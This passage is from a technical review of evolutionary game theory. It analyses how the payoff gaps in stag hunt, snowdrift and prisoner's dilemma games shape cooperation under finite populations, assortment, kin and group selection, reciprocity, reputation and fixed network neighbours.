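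In the quarter hunt with k = 1, a defector with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour earns (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25 on average by defecting and would earn (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 by cooperating, so they switch. The next player along then faces the same choice, so a single mistake can spread around the whole circle as long as not everybody revises at once. In general k adjacent cooperators are enough, so the expected wait is of order 1/ε^k for any population size, whereas under random matching it is of order 1/ε^((N − 1)x*). Leaving full cooperation takes at least one mistake for every k + 1 players, which is 50 mistakes in a circle of 100 with k = 1.

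When players meet only their neighbors, the population reaches the risk-dominant state sooner, whichever that is. In the two-thirds hunt, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbor and one defecting neighbor earns 1.5 and would earn 1.75 by defecting, so defection spreads around the circle.

Another objection, from James Bergin and Barton Lipman, is that people may make mistakes more often in some states than in others. Weidenholzer illustrates this with 101 players and a game whose tipping point, in the terms used here, is 60 per cent cooperators. It takes 40 mistakes to leave full cooperation and 60 to leave full defection, so defection should prevail if mistakes are equally likely in both states. But people who are unhappy with a poor state may experiment more. If each person errs with probability ε under defection and only ε² under cooperation, 40 mistakes under cooperation are as unlikely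 as 80 under defection, and cooperation prevails.

Kim and Wong showed that adding a third strategy can also reverse the result, even if that strategy is always worse for its user than cooperating or defecting. If it harms defectors who meet it twice as much as it harms cooperators, and the harm is large enough, one player who adopts it by mistake makes cooperation the best reply for everybody else. Neither objection holds in a large enough circle, where a small cluster can still start the spread and no local mistake can stop it everywhere.

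### When a single cooperator can take over

Kandori and colleagues counted simultaneous mistakes, but in the Moran process a lone mutant can also take over through a run of luck, even when the payoffs put it at a disadvantage. A strategy's fixation probability is the probability that it eventually spreads from one player to the whole population. If the game has no effect on reproduction, each of the N players is equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone, so the fixation probability is 1/N. Selection favours a cooperator's takeover if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N.

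Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, found that selection in a bistable game favours a single cooperator taking over if x* is below one third, provided that selection is weak (a small w) and the population is large. Their cooperators played tit for tat, a strategy for repeated meetings, but the result holds for any two strategies that are each the best reply to themselves.

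The derivation starts from the exact fixation probability of a single cooperator:

φ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ γ₁γ₂…γₖ), summed over k from 1 to N − 1

Here γⱼ is the probability that the number of cooperators falls from j to j − 1, divided by the probability that it rises to j + 1. If the game has no effect, every γⱼ is 1 and φ is 1/N. If selection is weak, γⱼ is approximately 1 − w × aⱼ, where aⱼ is the advantage of cooperating when there are j cooperators. Each product is then approximately 1 − w(a₁ + … + aₖ), and φ exceeds 1/N if these sums have a positive total.

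The advantage a₁ appears in all N − 1 sums, a₂ in N − 2 of them, and aⱼ in N − j. The advantage when cooperators are rare therefore counts most, since every successful takeover must pass through that stage. In a large population, the weight on a share x of cooperators is proportional to 1 − x, and the average share under these weights is one third. Because the advantage is a straight line in x, its weighted average equals its value at x = 1/3. A tipping point below one third makes that value positive. In payoffs, the condition is

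R + 2S > T + 2P

Intuitively, the factor of 2 arises because invaders meet residents on average twice as often as they meet each other during the invasion, according to *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012).

The quarter hunt satisfies the condition (4 against 3.5), but the two-thirds hunt does not (3 against 4.5). In a population of 100 with w = 0.01, a single cooperator takes over with probability 1.07 per cent in the quarter hunt and 0.77 per cent in the two-thirds hunt, compared with 1 per cent by chance alone. Even a cooperator favoured by selection nearly always fails, so success usually takes many attempts.

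Game B shows how this threshold relates to risk dominance. As both of its gaps shrink by the same amount, the tipping point falls from 1 to 0 and passes through four ranges.

| Both gaps of game B fall by | Tipping point x* | Single cooperator among defectors | Single defector among cooperators | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2/3 | Selection opposes takeover | Selection favours takeover | Defection |
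| 1 to 1.25 | 2/3 to 1/2 | Opposes | Opposes | Defection |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 1/2 to 1/3 | Opposes | Opposes | Cooperation |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1/3 to 0 | Favours | Opposes | Cooperation |

In the middle two ranges, selection protects both states against single mutants, but not equally well. Traulsen and Hauert show that in a large population, a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators exactly when x* is below one half. If mutations are so rare that each mutant's strategy takes over or dies out before the next mutation, the population spends more of its time in the risk-dominant state. In the pairwise comparison process, this holds at any intensity of selection, even when players often copy a worse strategy.

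The one-third law is more fragile because it holds only when N × w is small. When N × w is large, the replicator equation's prediction holds again, and a strategy that does badly while rare has almost no chance of taking over. Very small populations are also unfavourable to cooperators, because helping a partner there means helping a serious competitor. In the quarter hunt, selection favours a single cooperator only when there are more than 8 players.

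Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give an example that shows both limits. The payoffs R = 2.9, S = 1.8, T = 2.2 and P = 2 make a stag hunt with a tipping point of 2/9, and fitness equals payoff. Selection favours a cooperator taking over in populations of 10 to 76 players but opposes it in smaller and larger ones, even though 2/9 is well under one third.

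*Universality of weak selection* (2010) lists several models of reproduction and copying in which the one-third law holds, and discusses others in which it fails. The law can also fail when the population is growing. In simulations for *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016), stronger selection could raise a mutant's chances even when the tipping point was one third or more.

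### How long a mixture lasts

In a snowdrift game, selection pushes the population back towards x* from either side. But in a finite population where nobody mutates or experiments, chance will eventually eliminate one type, and then there is nobody left to copy it from. The population then stays at full cooperation or full defection, so the stable mixture predicted by the replicator equation is only temporary.

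Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculated how long a single mutant's strategy takes to take over a population when it succeeds. They counted time in steps of the Moran process, each of which replaces one player. Without selection, a takeover takes N(N − 1) steps on average. In a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, the time grows only like N ln N, so takeover in a large population is much faster than without selection. In a snowdrift game, the time grows exponentially with N, because the population must drift from x* to one end against selection.

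Take the snowdrift game with R = 3, S = 1, T = 3.5 and P = 0, whose mixture contains two thirds cooperators. If payoff is the whole of fitness, the expected lifetime of the mixture in this process is approximately:

| Population size | Lifetime in generations (N steps each) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 260 |
| 200 | 3,000 |
| 500 | 9 million |

The exponential part of this growth doubles the mixture's lifetime for about every 24 extra players. When the mixture does end, the population nearly always reaches full cooperation, which is closer to x* than full defection is.

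A mixture of 500 individuals would outlast any study, while a mixture of a few dozen would probably not outlast a long one. Traulsen and Hauert note that a mixture's lifetime also grows exponentially with the intensity of selection, w, so a game that hardly affects reproduction does little to preserve the mixture.

Stag hunts also involve very long waits, but there the wait is for a mutant to succeed. Antal and Scheuring found that the probability of a successful takeover shrinks exponentially with population size, so a large population stays in one state for a very long time. When a mutant does succeed, the change is quick. In a snowdrift game, the two types coexist during the long wait.

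Mistakes also have opposite effects in the two games. In a stag hunt, they eventually push the population out of a stable state. In a snowdrift game, they restore the mixture after chance has destroyed it, because either type tends to spread when it is rare. A type reintroduced by mistake may die out again by chance, but after further mistakes it will eventually spread, and the population will return to near x*.

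## Relatives, repeated meetings and reputation

Games A and B both end in full defection unless something weakens the incentives to defect. Assortment, the tendency of players to meet others of their own type, can weaken them. It can arise because relatives often inherit the same strategy, animals that never travel far keep meeting their kin, and people seek out others who behave as they do.

### Meeting one's own type

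Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, trace the usual model to the biologist Alan Grafen, who proposed it in 1979. With probability r a player meets someone of its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The average payoffs are then:

cooperator: rR + (1 − r)[xR + (1 − x)S]

defector: rP + (1 − r)[xT + (1 − x)P]

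Subtracting the second from the first gives

advantage = r(R − P) − (1 − r)[xG + (1 − x)F]

In the sorted meetings cooperators earn R − P more than defectors, and in the random ones they lose as much as before. The result is the ordinary replicator equation with two new gaps:

G′ = (1 − r)G − r(R − P)

F′ = (1 − r)F − r(R − P)

Both gaps shrink by the same factor and then by the same amount, so their order never changes and the smaller one reaches zero first. At r = 0.3, game A has G′ = 0.8 and F′ = −0.25, which makes it a snowdrift game in which the population settles at about 24 per cent cooperators (0.25/1.05). Game B has G′ = −0.25 and F′ = 0.8, which makes it a stag hunt with a tipping point at about 76 per cent cooperators.

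| r | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | No cooperators | No cooperators |
| 0.25 | Stable mixture, 11% cooperators | Tipping point at 89% |
| 0.3 | Stable mixture, 24% cooperators | Tipping point at 76% |
| 0.4 | Stable mixture, 56% cooperators | Tipping point at 44% |
| 0.45 | Stable mixture, 76% cooperators | Tipping point at 24% |
| More than 0.5 | Everyone cooperates | Everyone cooperates |

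In general, the temptation gap disappears at r = G/(G + R − P) and the punishment gap at r = F/(F + R − P). Ilan Eshel and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza showed in 1982 that cooperative dilemmas have two such thresholds. When r is above the higher threshold, cooperation is the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

In a finite population a single number can matter more than either threshold. Cooney and colleagues put Grafen's assortment into a Moran process and calculated when a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than the reverse. In terms of the gaps, the condition is

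r > (G + F)/[G + F + 2(R − P)]

at any strength of selection. Only the sum of the gaps counts, and it is 2.5 in both games, so both have a threshold of about 0.38. At that level of assortment the stable mixture of game A and the tipping point of game B both stand at one half. If mutations are rare, the population spends most of its time fully cooperating above the threshold and fully defecting below it, in either game. Game A's mixture lasts only until chance destroys it, which in a large population can take extremely long.

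### Two ways to count relatives

Biologists usually discuss cooperation between relatives using Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton proposed in 1964. Under this rule, helping evolves if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. Grafen's model gives the same answer for the donation game, because both gaps equal c and R − P equals b − c, so relatedness reduces both gaps to zero at r = c/b. When the gaps are unequal, the answer depends on how one counts relatives' payoffs.

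Taylor and Nowak use a method that John Maynard Smith had suggested for the hawk-dove game. Each player adds r times the partner's payoff to its own, and dividing by 1 + r keeps the pair's total unchanged. R and P stay the same, S becomes (S + rT)/(1 + r), and T becomes (T + rS)/(1 + r). The gaps T − R and P − S therefore both fall by r(T − S)/(1 + r). At r = 0.3 that amount is 1.04 in both games, which gives game A a mixture with 36 per cent cooperators and game B a tipping point at 64 per cent. Cooperation can first persist at r = 0.125 instead of 0.2, but it takes over completely only above 0.8 instead of 0.5.

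The two methods predict the same kinds of outcome for each game but give different numbers. The economist Theodore Bergstrom explains the difference in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (2000) by distinguishing inclusive fitness, which counts the help a player gives to relatives, from personal fitness, which counts the help it receives from them. Maynard Smith's method uses inclusive fitness. Grafen objected that a player is more likely to meet its own strategy than it would be under random pairing, and W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted the objection.

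Bergstrom then checked personal fitness against a genetic model of siblings who inherit one gene from each parent. A rare dominant mutation makes its carriers play a new strategy. A carrier's sibling also carries the mutation with probability r = 1/4 + s/4, where s is the chance that two children of the same mother share a father. The carrier's chance of survival is r times its payoff against its own strategy plus 1 − r times its payoff against the usual one, as in Grafen's model. Half-siblings have r = 1/4, so a rare cooperative mutation can spread among defecting half-siblings who play game A but not game B.

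Maynard Smith's numbers are still useful, because Grafen found that inclusive fitness gives the right answer for the hawk-dove game if each individual inherits a probability of choosing each move instead of a fixed move. The same holds for game A. At r = 0.3, a population of individuals who always cooperate or always defect settles at 24 per cent cooperators, while a population whose members can inherit any probability of cooperating settles at a probability of 36 per cent.

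Tudge, Brede and colleagues (2014), in *Hamilton's Rule in Non-Additive Games*, defend Hamilton's rule against the charge that it works only when the gaps are equal. They argue that any symmetric game can be transformed into an additive one, in which costs and benefits add up. This may rescue the rule, but b or c in the transformed game must then depend on how many others cooperate, because in game A at r = 0.3 cooperating is better than defecting only when cooperators make up less than 24 per cent of the population.

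### Competition between groups

Taylor and Nowak also treat group selection, in which both groups and individuals compete. They use a model by Arne Traulsen and Nowak with m groups of at most n members. Players meet only members of their own group. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce more, and their offspring join the same group. A full group occasionally splits in two, and a randomly chosen group then dies out.

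A new strategy has to win inside one group and then spread from group to group. Inside a group the ordinary game applies. Between groups, cooperators always earn R and defectors always earn P, because by then each group contains one type only. When selection is weak and m and n are large, adding the two payoff tables, weighted by n and m, predicts the overall chance of success. Divided by m + n, the combined table is exactly the one for assortment, with

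r = m/(m + n)

With 25 groups, for example, r exceeds 0.2 if the groups have fewer than 100 members, so cooperators can spread from rarity in game A. In game B they can do so only if the groups have fewer than 25 members, which raises r above 0.5.

Laurent Lehmann and colleagues argued in 2007 that kin selection and group selection are the same process. Taylor and Nowak reject this, partly because members of groups that compete culturally need not be relatives, and partly because Lehmann's derivation covers only games with equal gaps. Yet Taylor and Nowak's table for groups has the form Grafen devised for relatives, even when the gaps are unequal. The formula gives the same outcome for a given amount of sorting, whatever produced it.

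A single table cannot represent groups that stay mixed while they compete. Cooney (2019), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, follows the whole distribution of groups, from all defectors to all cooperators. Inside each group the replicator equation applies, and groups multiply according to their members' average payoff, with a strength λ relative to the competition inside them. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives only if

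λ > θG/(R − P)

where θ describes how scarce nearly all-cooperating groups are at the start. It equals 1 if the groups are spread evenly over all shares of cooperators. With θ = 1 the threshold is 1 in game A and 0.25 in game B. The punishment gap plays no part, because what limits cooperation here is how fast defectors spread inside the most cooperative groups.

Above the threshold, the model has a steady state with an average payoff of R − θG/λ, which stays below R however strong the competition between groups. In games where a mixture of cooperators and defectors gives the highest average payoff, such as the earlier one with T = 9 and S = 0, competition between groups can therefore never bring the population to that mixture. Cooney calls this the shadow of lower-level selection.

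Assortment within groups can remove the conflict by changing how much cooperation is best for the group. In this game, full cooperation is best for a group once r reaches 0.6, because pairs in which one player exploits the other become rare enough that their high joint payoff no longer outweighs the benefit of full cooperation.

### Repeated meetings

Two players who meet again can make their behaviour depend on what happened before, which biologists call direct reciprocity. Taylor and Nowak reduce it to two strategies. Defectors always defect. Cooperators play tit for tat: they cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move. After each round there is another with probability w, so a pair meets 1/(1 − w) times on average. (Here w no longer stands for the intensity of selection.)

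With w = 0.75 a pair plays four rounds on average, and the total payoffs are:

| | Own strategy | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | Tit for tat | 12 | 3.5 |
| | Always defect | 8 | 4 |
| Game B | Tit for tat | 12 | 2 |
| | Always defect | 6.5 | 4 |

A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector loses P − S in the first round and nothing afterwards. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains T − R in the first round and then earns P instead of R in every later one. Averaged over the rounds, the gaps are:

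G′ = (1 − w)G − w(R − P)

F′ = (1 − w)F

Repetition changes the temptation gap exactly as assortment does, with w in place of r. The punishment gap shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, because a lone tit-for-tat player in a population of defectors never meets another cooperator, whereas a rare cooperator under assortment sometimes does.

Repetition therefore turns both prisoner's dilemmas into bistable stag hunts, game A when w exceeds 0.5 and game B when it exceeds 0.2. At w = 0.75 the tipping points are 0.5/4.5, or about 11 per cent, for game A and 2/7.5, or about 27 per cent, for game B. Game A's punishment gap is larger than its temptation gap from w = 0.43 upwards, so the game changes from temptation-driven to punishment-driven before it becomes bistable.

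Which game is better for reciprocity depends on how long players keep meeting. If w is between 0.2 and 0.5, tit for tat can resist defectors only in game B, because the temptation gap determines whether defectors can invade a population of reciprocators. In longer relationships they can no longer invade, and the loss from being exploited once by each defector matters instead. Game A has the lower tipping point from w = 5/9 upwards.

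Reciprocity still has to become common enough to pass its tipping point. In a large population with weak selection, the one-third law implies that selection favours the takeover of a lone tit-for-tat player in both games at w = 0.75, but this happens by luck and after many failed attempts. A little assortment is a more reliable way past the tipping point. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, found that reciprocity alone may be stable but cannot invade a population of non-cooperators, and that a small amount of it can greatly lower the relatedness that cooperation needs. When the repeated game is put into Grafen's model with w = 0.75, tit for tat spreads from rarity once r exceeds 0.06 in game A and 0.2 in game B, compared with 0.2 and 0.5 for unconditional cooperation in a single meeting. Tit for tat then takes over completely, because the temptation gap is already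 negative.

### Reputation

In indirect reciprocity, players respond to what a partner has done to others. In Taylor and Nowak's model, cooperators know a partner's reputation with probability q and help everyone except known defectors. A defector therefore exploits a cooperator with probability 1 − q. Otherwise the cooperator refuses to help, and both get P. The gaps are the same as in the repeated game, with q in place of w. If q is three quarters, the tipping points are again 11 and 27 per cent.

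This equivalence assumes that two cooperators always earn R, as in the table. For that to hold, a cooperator must keep a good reputation after refusing to help a known defector. If onlookers counted every refusal as a defection, cooperators would start refusing to help one another, and the temptation gap would fall by less than the formula gives.

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025), players instead know how much each partner cares about others. Each player chooses rationally, valuing an outcome at 1 − δ times its own payoff plus δ times its partner's. It cooperates with a cooperator if δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and with a defector if δ is above (P − S)/(T − S). These thresholds are 0.44 and 0.11 in game A, and 0.11 and 0.44 in game B. A player with δ = 0.3 therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against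 cooperators in game A, but does whatever its partner does in game B.

In the simulated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, cooperation evolved once R exceeded 4, even though reproduction in the model depends on the real payoffs, which caring about others would seem to reduce. Selfish players received less cooperation because conditional cooperators refused to cooperate with them. The two thresholds imply that such conditional cooperators can exist only in a punishment-driven game. The argument also assumes that players know their partners' preferences, which is plausible in a small group but much less so among strangers.

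### The five rules compared

The literature calls these four mechanisms and fixed neighbours Nowak's five rules, after a paper Martin Nowak published in 2006. Written as changes to the gaps, with repeated payoffs averaged over rounds, Taylor and Nowak's five tables are:

| Mechanism | Temptation gap becomes | Punishment gap becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated meetings | (1 − w)G − w(R − P) | (1 − w)F |
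| Reputation | (1 − q)G − q(R − P) | (1 − q)F |
| Group selection, r = m/(m + n) | (1 − r)G − r(R − P) | (1 − r)F − r(R − P) |
| Relatedness | G − r(T − S)/(1 + r) | F − r(T − S)/(1 + r) |
| Fixed neighbours | G − H | F − H |

H depends on the payoffs and on the number of neighbours. The last three rows treat both gaps alike, so a game keeps its type. (Taylor and Nowak's conclusion accidentally swaps the conditions for coexistence and bistability. Their introduction has them the right way round.)

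In 2018 Ito and Tanimoto compared the rules on their map of scaled gaps. For instance, if both gaps start at 0.1, which is a mild dilemma, a one-in-ten chance of another round changes the punishment gap to 0.09 and the temptation gap to −0.01, just inside the stag hunt quadrant. Relatedness of 0.2 instead changes both gaps to −0.1, which removes the dilemma.

On Ito and Tanimoto's map, repeated meetings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and a snowdrift game into a harmony game, but cannot change a game's class in any other way. Relatedness, group selection and fixed neighbours can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game or a harmony game, and a stag hunt into a harmony game. Ito and Tanimoto therefore call direct reciprocity the "originator" of cooperation and the other three its boosters. These labels fit the mathematics badly, because repeated meetings leave the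 punishment gap positive and so cannot start cooperation from a few scattered individuals, while the three boosters can.

The 2018 paper also wrongly concludes that reputation never changes the class of a game. Its formula for the temptation gap under reputation can give a value below zero, and its formula for the punishment gap uses a defector's payoff against a cooperator instead of P. In their 2020 paper, Ito and Tanimoto state that direct and indirect reciprocity of equal strength move any given game to the same point. All five rules can therefore change a game's class.

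The "sixth mechanism" proposed in the 2020 paper, in which players value a gain by the logarithm of the wealth it leaves them with, does keep the game in the same class. A logarithm preserves the order of the payoffs, so a prisoner's dilemma remains one, but it shrinks the gaps between high payoffs relative to the gaps between low ones. In game A, the scaled gaps are 1 for temptation and 0.25 for punishment. They become 0.58 and 0.42 for a player with a wealth of 1, and 0.48 and 0.59 for a player with a wealth of 0.1. A very poor player therefore faces a punishment-driven game, while a rich one faces a temptation-driven game.

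### What two strategies leave out

Each of these tables includes only one kind of cooperator and one kind of defector, a simplification that matters most for repeated meetings. Suppose everyone plays tit for tat and a few players begin to cooperate unconditionally. As long as there are no defectors, they earn as much as everyone else, so their number can drift upwards. At w = 0.75, a defector earns more than the residents once a third of them cooperate unconditionally in game A, or 73 per cent in game B. Full cooperation is thus less secure than the two-strategy table suggests, especially where the temptation gap is large. The title of *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) states the wider point bluntly.

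Players may also respond by degrees. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, study players who cooperate with probability p after the partner has cooperated and with probability q after the partner has defected. Their pairs play indefinitely, and evolution proceeds by small mutations in p and q. The model also links payoffs to a shared resource, but with payoffs held fixed its equations reduce to a simple condition. Write d = p − q for how strongly players respond to each other, and C for the population's long-run rate of cooperation. Then cooperation increases when

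d(T − P) − F + (1 + d)(F − G)C > 0

In the donation game this condition is d > c/b, which is Hamilton's rule with responsiveness in place of relatedness. With d = 0.3, cooperation increases in game A when the share of C is below 36 per cent and decreases above that. In game B it increases only when the share of C is above 64 per cent.

Maynard Smith's method gave the same numbers for relatives with r = 0.3, for a similar reason. A player who cooperates a little more gets d times as much extra cooperation back, which has the same effect on its payoff as caring about a relative's payoff has on its inclusive fitness. Repeated meetings therefore make a temptation-driven game bistable when the only choice is between tit for tat and constant defection, but players whose responses can vary gradually may settle on partial cooperation instead.

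## Fixed neighbours on lattices and regular networks

Grafen's model assumes that players meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Players who stay in one place and copy their neighbours create this assortment, because a strategy can spread only to the next site. How much the resulting clusters help cooperation depends on the game and, far more than researchers first thought, on how players replace or copy one another.

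### Why a block of cooperators can survive

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed one player on each square of a lattice. Each player met its eight nearest neighbours and added up the payoffs. All players then simultaneously copied their highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than they had, a rule called unconditional imitation. R was 1, S and P were both about 0, and T lay between 1 and 2, so the punishment gap was practically zero and temptation was the only real reason to defect. In a well-mixed population, defectors take over at any such T. On the lattice, cooperators survived in large numbers, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) show in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*.

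To see why, take a straight border with cooperators on one side and defectors on the other. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns 5R + 3S. A defector just across the border has three cooperating neighbours and five defecting ones, so it earns 3T + 5P. The cooperator earns more if

T − S < (5/3)(R − P), or equivalently G + F < (2/3)(R − P)

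The defectors on the border then copy the cooperators, and the border advances one row each step. In Nowak and May's game this happens when T is below 5/3. Roca and colleagues found that the same condition marks the main dividing line between full cooperation and full defection in their simulations with this rule.

Only the sum of the gaps matters at a straight border, so games A and B behave alike there. The sum is 2.5 in both, above the limit of 1.33, so cooperators cannot advance. They do not retreat either, because a cooperator on the border copies its highest-earning neighbour, which is a cooperator one row further in. That neighbour has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 24, while the defectors across the border earn only 20 in game A and 15.5 in game B. A three-by-three block of cooperators also survives when surrounded by defectors, because its centre earns 24 and every other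 member touches it. A single cooperator earns 4 in game A and −8 in game B, while the defectors around it earn 12 and 10.5, so it switches to defection at once.

In 2001, Christoph Hauert proposed a rule of thumb that what happens to cooperation on a lattice depends on whether three-by-three clusters are stable and grow. Roca and colleagues confirmed this for unconditional imitation with eight neighbours, but found that no small set of cluster shapes determines the outcome when copying is partly random.

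Nowak and May's players also all revised their strategies at once. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in 1993 that, for one of the values of T in the original study, cooperation disappeared when players revised one at a time. Roca and colleagues tested both kinds of timing in all four kinds of game and found that timing rarely matters. Under unconditional imitation, it made an important difference only in a small group of snowdrift games, which includes the case Huberman and Glance examined.

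### A replicator equation for networks

Counting neighbours along a border works for regularly shaped clusters, but most clusters are irregular. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) found a general equation by assuming weak selection and placing players on a large random regular network, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, k, assigned at random.

Under death-birth updating, a randomly chosen player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site with their offspring, with chances proportional to fitness. The share of cooperators then follows the ordinary replicator equation, except that both gaps fall by the same amount:

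H = [(k + 1)(R − P) − T + S] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

The formula follows from counting neighbours. When selection is weak, the overall share of cooperators, x, changes slowly, while copying quickly groups players with the same strategy into patches. Besides any given neighbour, a player has k − 1 others. On average, one of these shares the player's strategy because of this grouping, and the other k − 2 resemble random members of the population.

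Now suppose that a site falls empty, and a cooperator and a defector next to it compete for it. Three things separate their payoffs:

- The neighbour with the same strategy gives the cooperator R and the defector P, so the cooperator gains R − P.
- Each of the k − 2 random neighbours costs the cooperator xG + (1 − x)F, as in a well-mixed population.
- Both competitors also played the neighbour who died, which costs the cooperator G if that neighbour cooperated and F if it defected.

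The dead neighbour was a cooperator with probability [(k − 2)x + 1]/k. Adding the three parts and dividing by (k − 2)(k + 1)/k gives the advantage of cooperating as H − [xG + (1 − x)F]. The division changes only the speed of the dynamics.

With three neighbours, H is (4 × 2 − 4.5)/4 = 0.875 in both game A and game B. Game A's gaps become 1.125 and −0.375, so the population settles at 25 per cent cooperators. Game B's gaps become −0.375 and 1.125, so its tipping point is at 75 per cent cooperators. At game A's stable mixture, compared with the competing defector, the cooperator gains 2 from the neighbour with the same strategy but loses 0.875 from the random neighbour and 1.125 from the dead neighbour, so the two competitors have equal payoffs.

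In that mixture, 62.5 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 12.5 per cent of a defector's. Cooperators therefore earn an average of about 2.06 per meeting, and defectors 1.5. Although cooperators earn more on average, they do not spread, because they compete only with nearby defectors, who earn more than defectors elsewhere.

| Neighbours | H in both games | Game A | Game B |
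|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 | Stable mixture, 25% cooperators | Tipping point at 75% |
| 4 | 0.55 | Stable mixture, 3% cooperators | Tipping point at 97% |
| 5 or more | 0.42 or less | No cooperators | No cooperators |

Ohtsuki and Nowak give two examples of the prisoner's dilemma with three neighbours. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, the population settles at one half cooperators. With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, it has a tipping point at 5/7 cooperators.

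H also shrinks as the gaps G and F grow, because T − S equals (R − P) + G + F. Fixed neighbours therefore help cooperation most where the dilemma is already mild. When Ito and Tanimoto plot games by their scaled gaps, the shrinking of H distorts a square of games, whereas repeated meetings and group selection keep its sides parallel to the axes.

For the donation game, H exceeds c exactly when b/c > k. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues published this result earlier in 2006, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. They tested it by simulating a single cooperator among defectors a million times for each setting, in populations of 100 or 500 players with 2 to 10 neighbours each and a selection strength of 0.01. The cooperator began to do better than chance at roughly the predicted ratio, and the match was closer in the larger population.

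Cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio in a finite population than in an infinite one. For regular networks of N players with k neighbours each, Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025) quote the exact condition b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2) in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*. With 100 players and four neighbours each, the benefit must be 4.26 times the cost instead of 4. If players have more than N/2 neighbours, the threshold is negative, and no benefit is large enough.

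Ohtsuki and colleagues point out the likeness to Hamilton's rule, with 1/k in place of relatedness. The likeness extends only partly to games with unequal gaps. Game A's mixture and game B's tipping point both reach one half when G + F equals 2(R − P)/(k − 1). If r = 1/k, this is the threshold Cooney and colleagues found for Grafen's model. The two models differ away from one half. In game A, assortment of 1/3 produces a mixture with 33 per cent cooperators, whereas three fixed neighbours produce one with 25 per cent.

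The equation assumes weak selection, a very large population and k of at least 3. Its derivation also uses pair approximation, which ignores any direct influence of a neighbour's neighbour. This works well on a large random network, where two neighbours of the same player are rarely neighbours of each other. On a square lattice with eight neighbours per player, however, three sevenths of such pairs are neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak expect the equation to remain a good approximation for many other networks and for stronger selection, but did not prove it.

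### Birth before death

The rule for replacing players seems a technical detail, yet it can remove the whole benefit of clustering. Under birth-death updating, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The competition that matters is now between a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. The cooperator still has one extra cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself next door. On average, both therefore have the same number of cooperating neighbours, and the defector also avoids the cost of cooperating. The reduction in the gaps becomes

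H = −(G + F)/(k − 2)

This is negative in every prisoner's dilemma, so both gaps grow. With three neighbours, they grow by 2.5 in games A and B. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that pairwise comparison, in which a player compares payoffs with one random neighbour, leads to the same equation.

Imitation updating lies between these extremes. A random player either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness. Cooperation in the donation game then requires b/c > k + 2. In games A and B, H is −0.25 with three neighbours and at most 0.13 with more, so cooperators die out on all these networks.

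The formulas also apply to snowdrift games and stag hunts. These are the predictions for eight neighbours, using two snowdrift games and the two stag hunts from earlier sections:

| Game | Well-mixed | Death-birth | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift (R = 3, S = 1.5, T = 4, P = 1) | 33% cooperators | 52% | 28% |
| Snowdrift (R = 3, S = 1, T = 3.5, P = 0) | 67% cooperators | 97% | 72% |
| Two-thirds hunt | Tipping point at 67% | 48% | 72% |
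| Quarter hunt | Tipping point at 25% | 9% | 17% |
| Games A and B | No cooperators | No cooperators | No cooperators |

Death-birth updating helps cooperators in all four games with an interior rest point. Birth-death updating moves that rest point further from one half. It therefore helps cooperators in a snowdrift game only if they would be the majority in a well-mixed population, and in a stag hunt only if cooperation is risk-dominant.

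Ohtsuki and Nowak illustrate the effect on stag hunts with a game in which R = a, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 2. In a well-mixed population, more starting points lead to cooperation than to defection only if a is above 3, although everyone would prefer full cooperation to full defection once a is above 2. Death-birth updating with three neighbours lowers the threshold from 3 to 2.5.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, have since derived a condition for death-birth updating that covers any two-player game on any fixed network. One term in the condition is T + S − R − P, which equals G − F, multiplied by a measure of how strategies cluster among three players at a time. This term is zero in the donation game, where only clustering between pairs matters. When G and F differ, clustering among three players matters too,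 so a network's threshold for the donation game is not enough to predict what happens in game A or game B.

### Fewer cooperators in the snowdrift game

By the early 2000s, many researchers believed that spatial structure helps cooperation in general. But Iyer and Killingback (2016) note in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* that a large majority of lattice studies used the prisoner's dilemma or variants of it.

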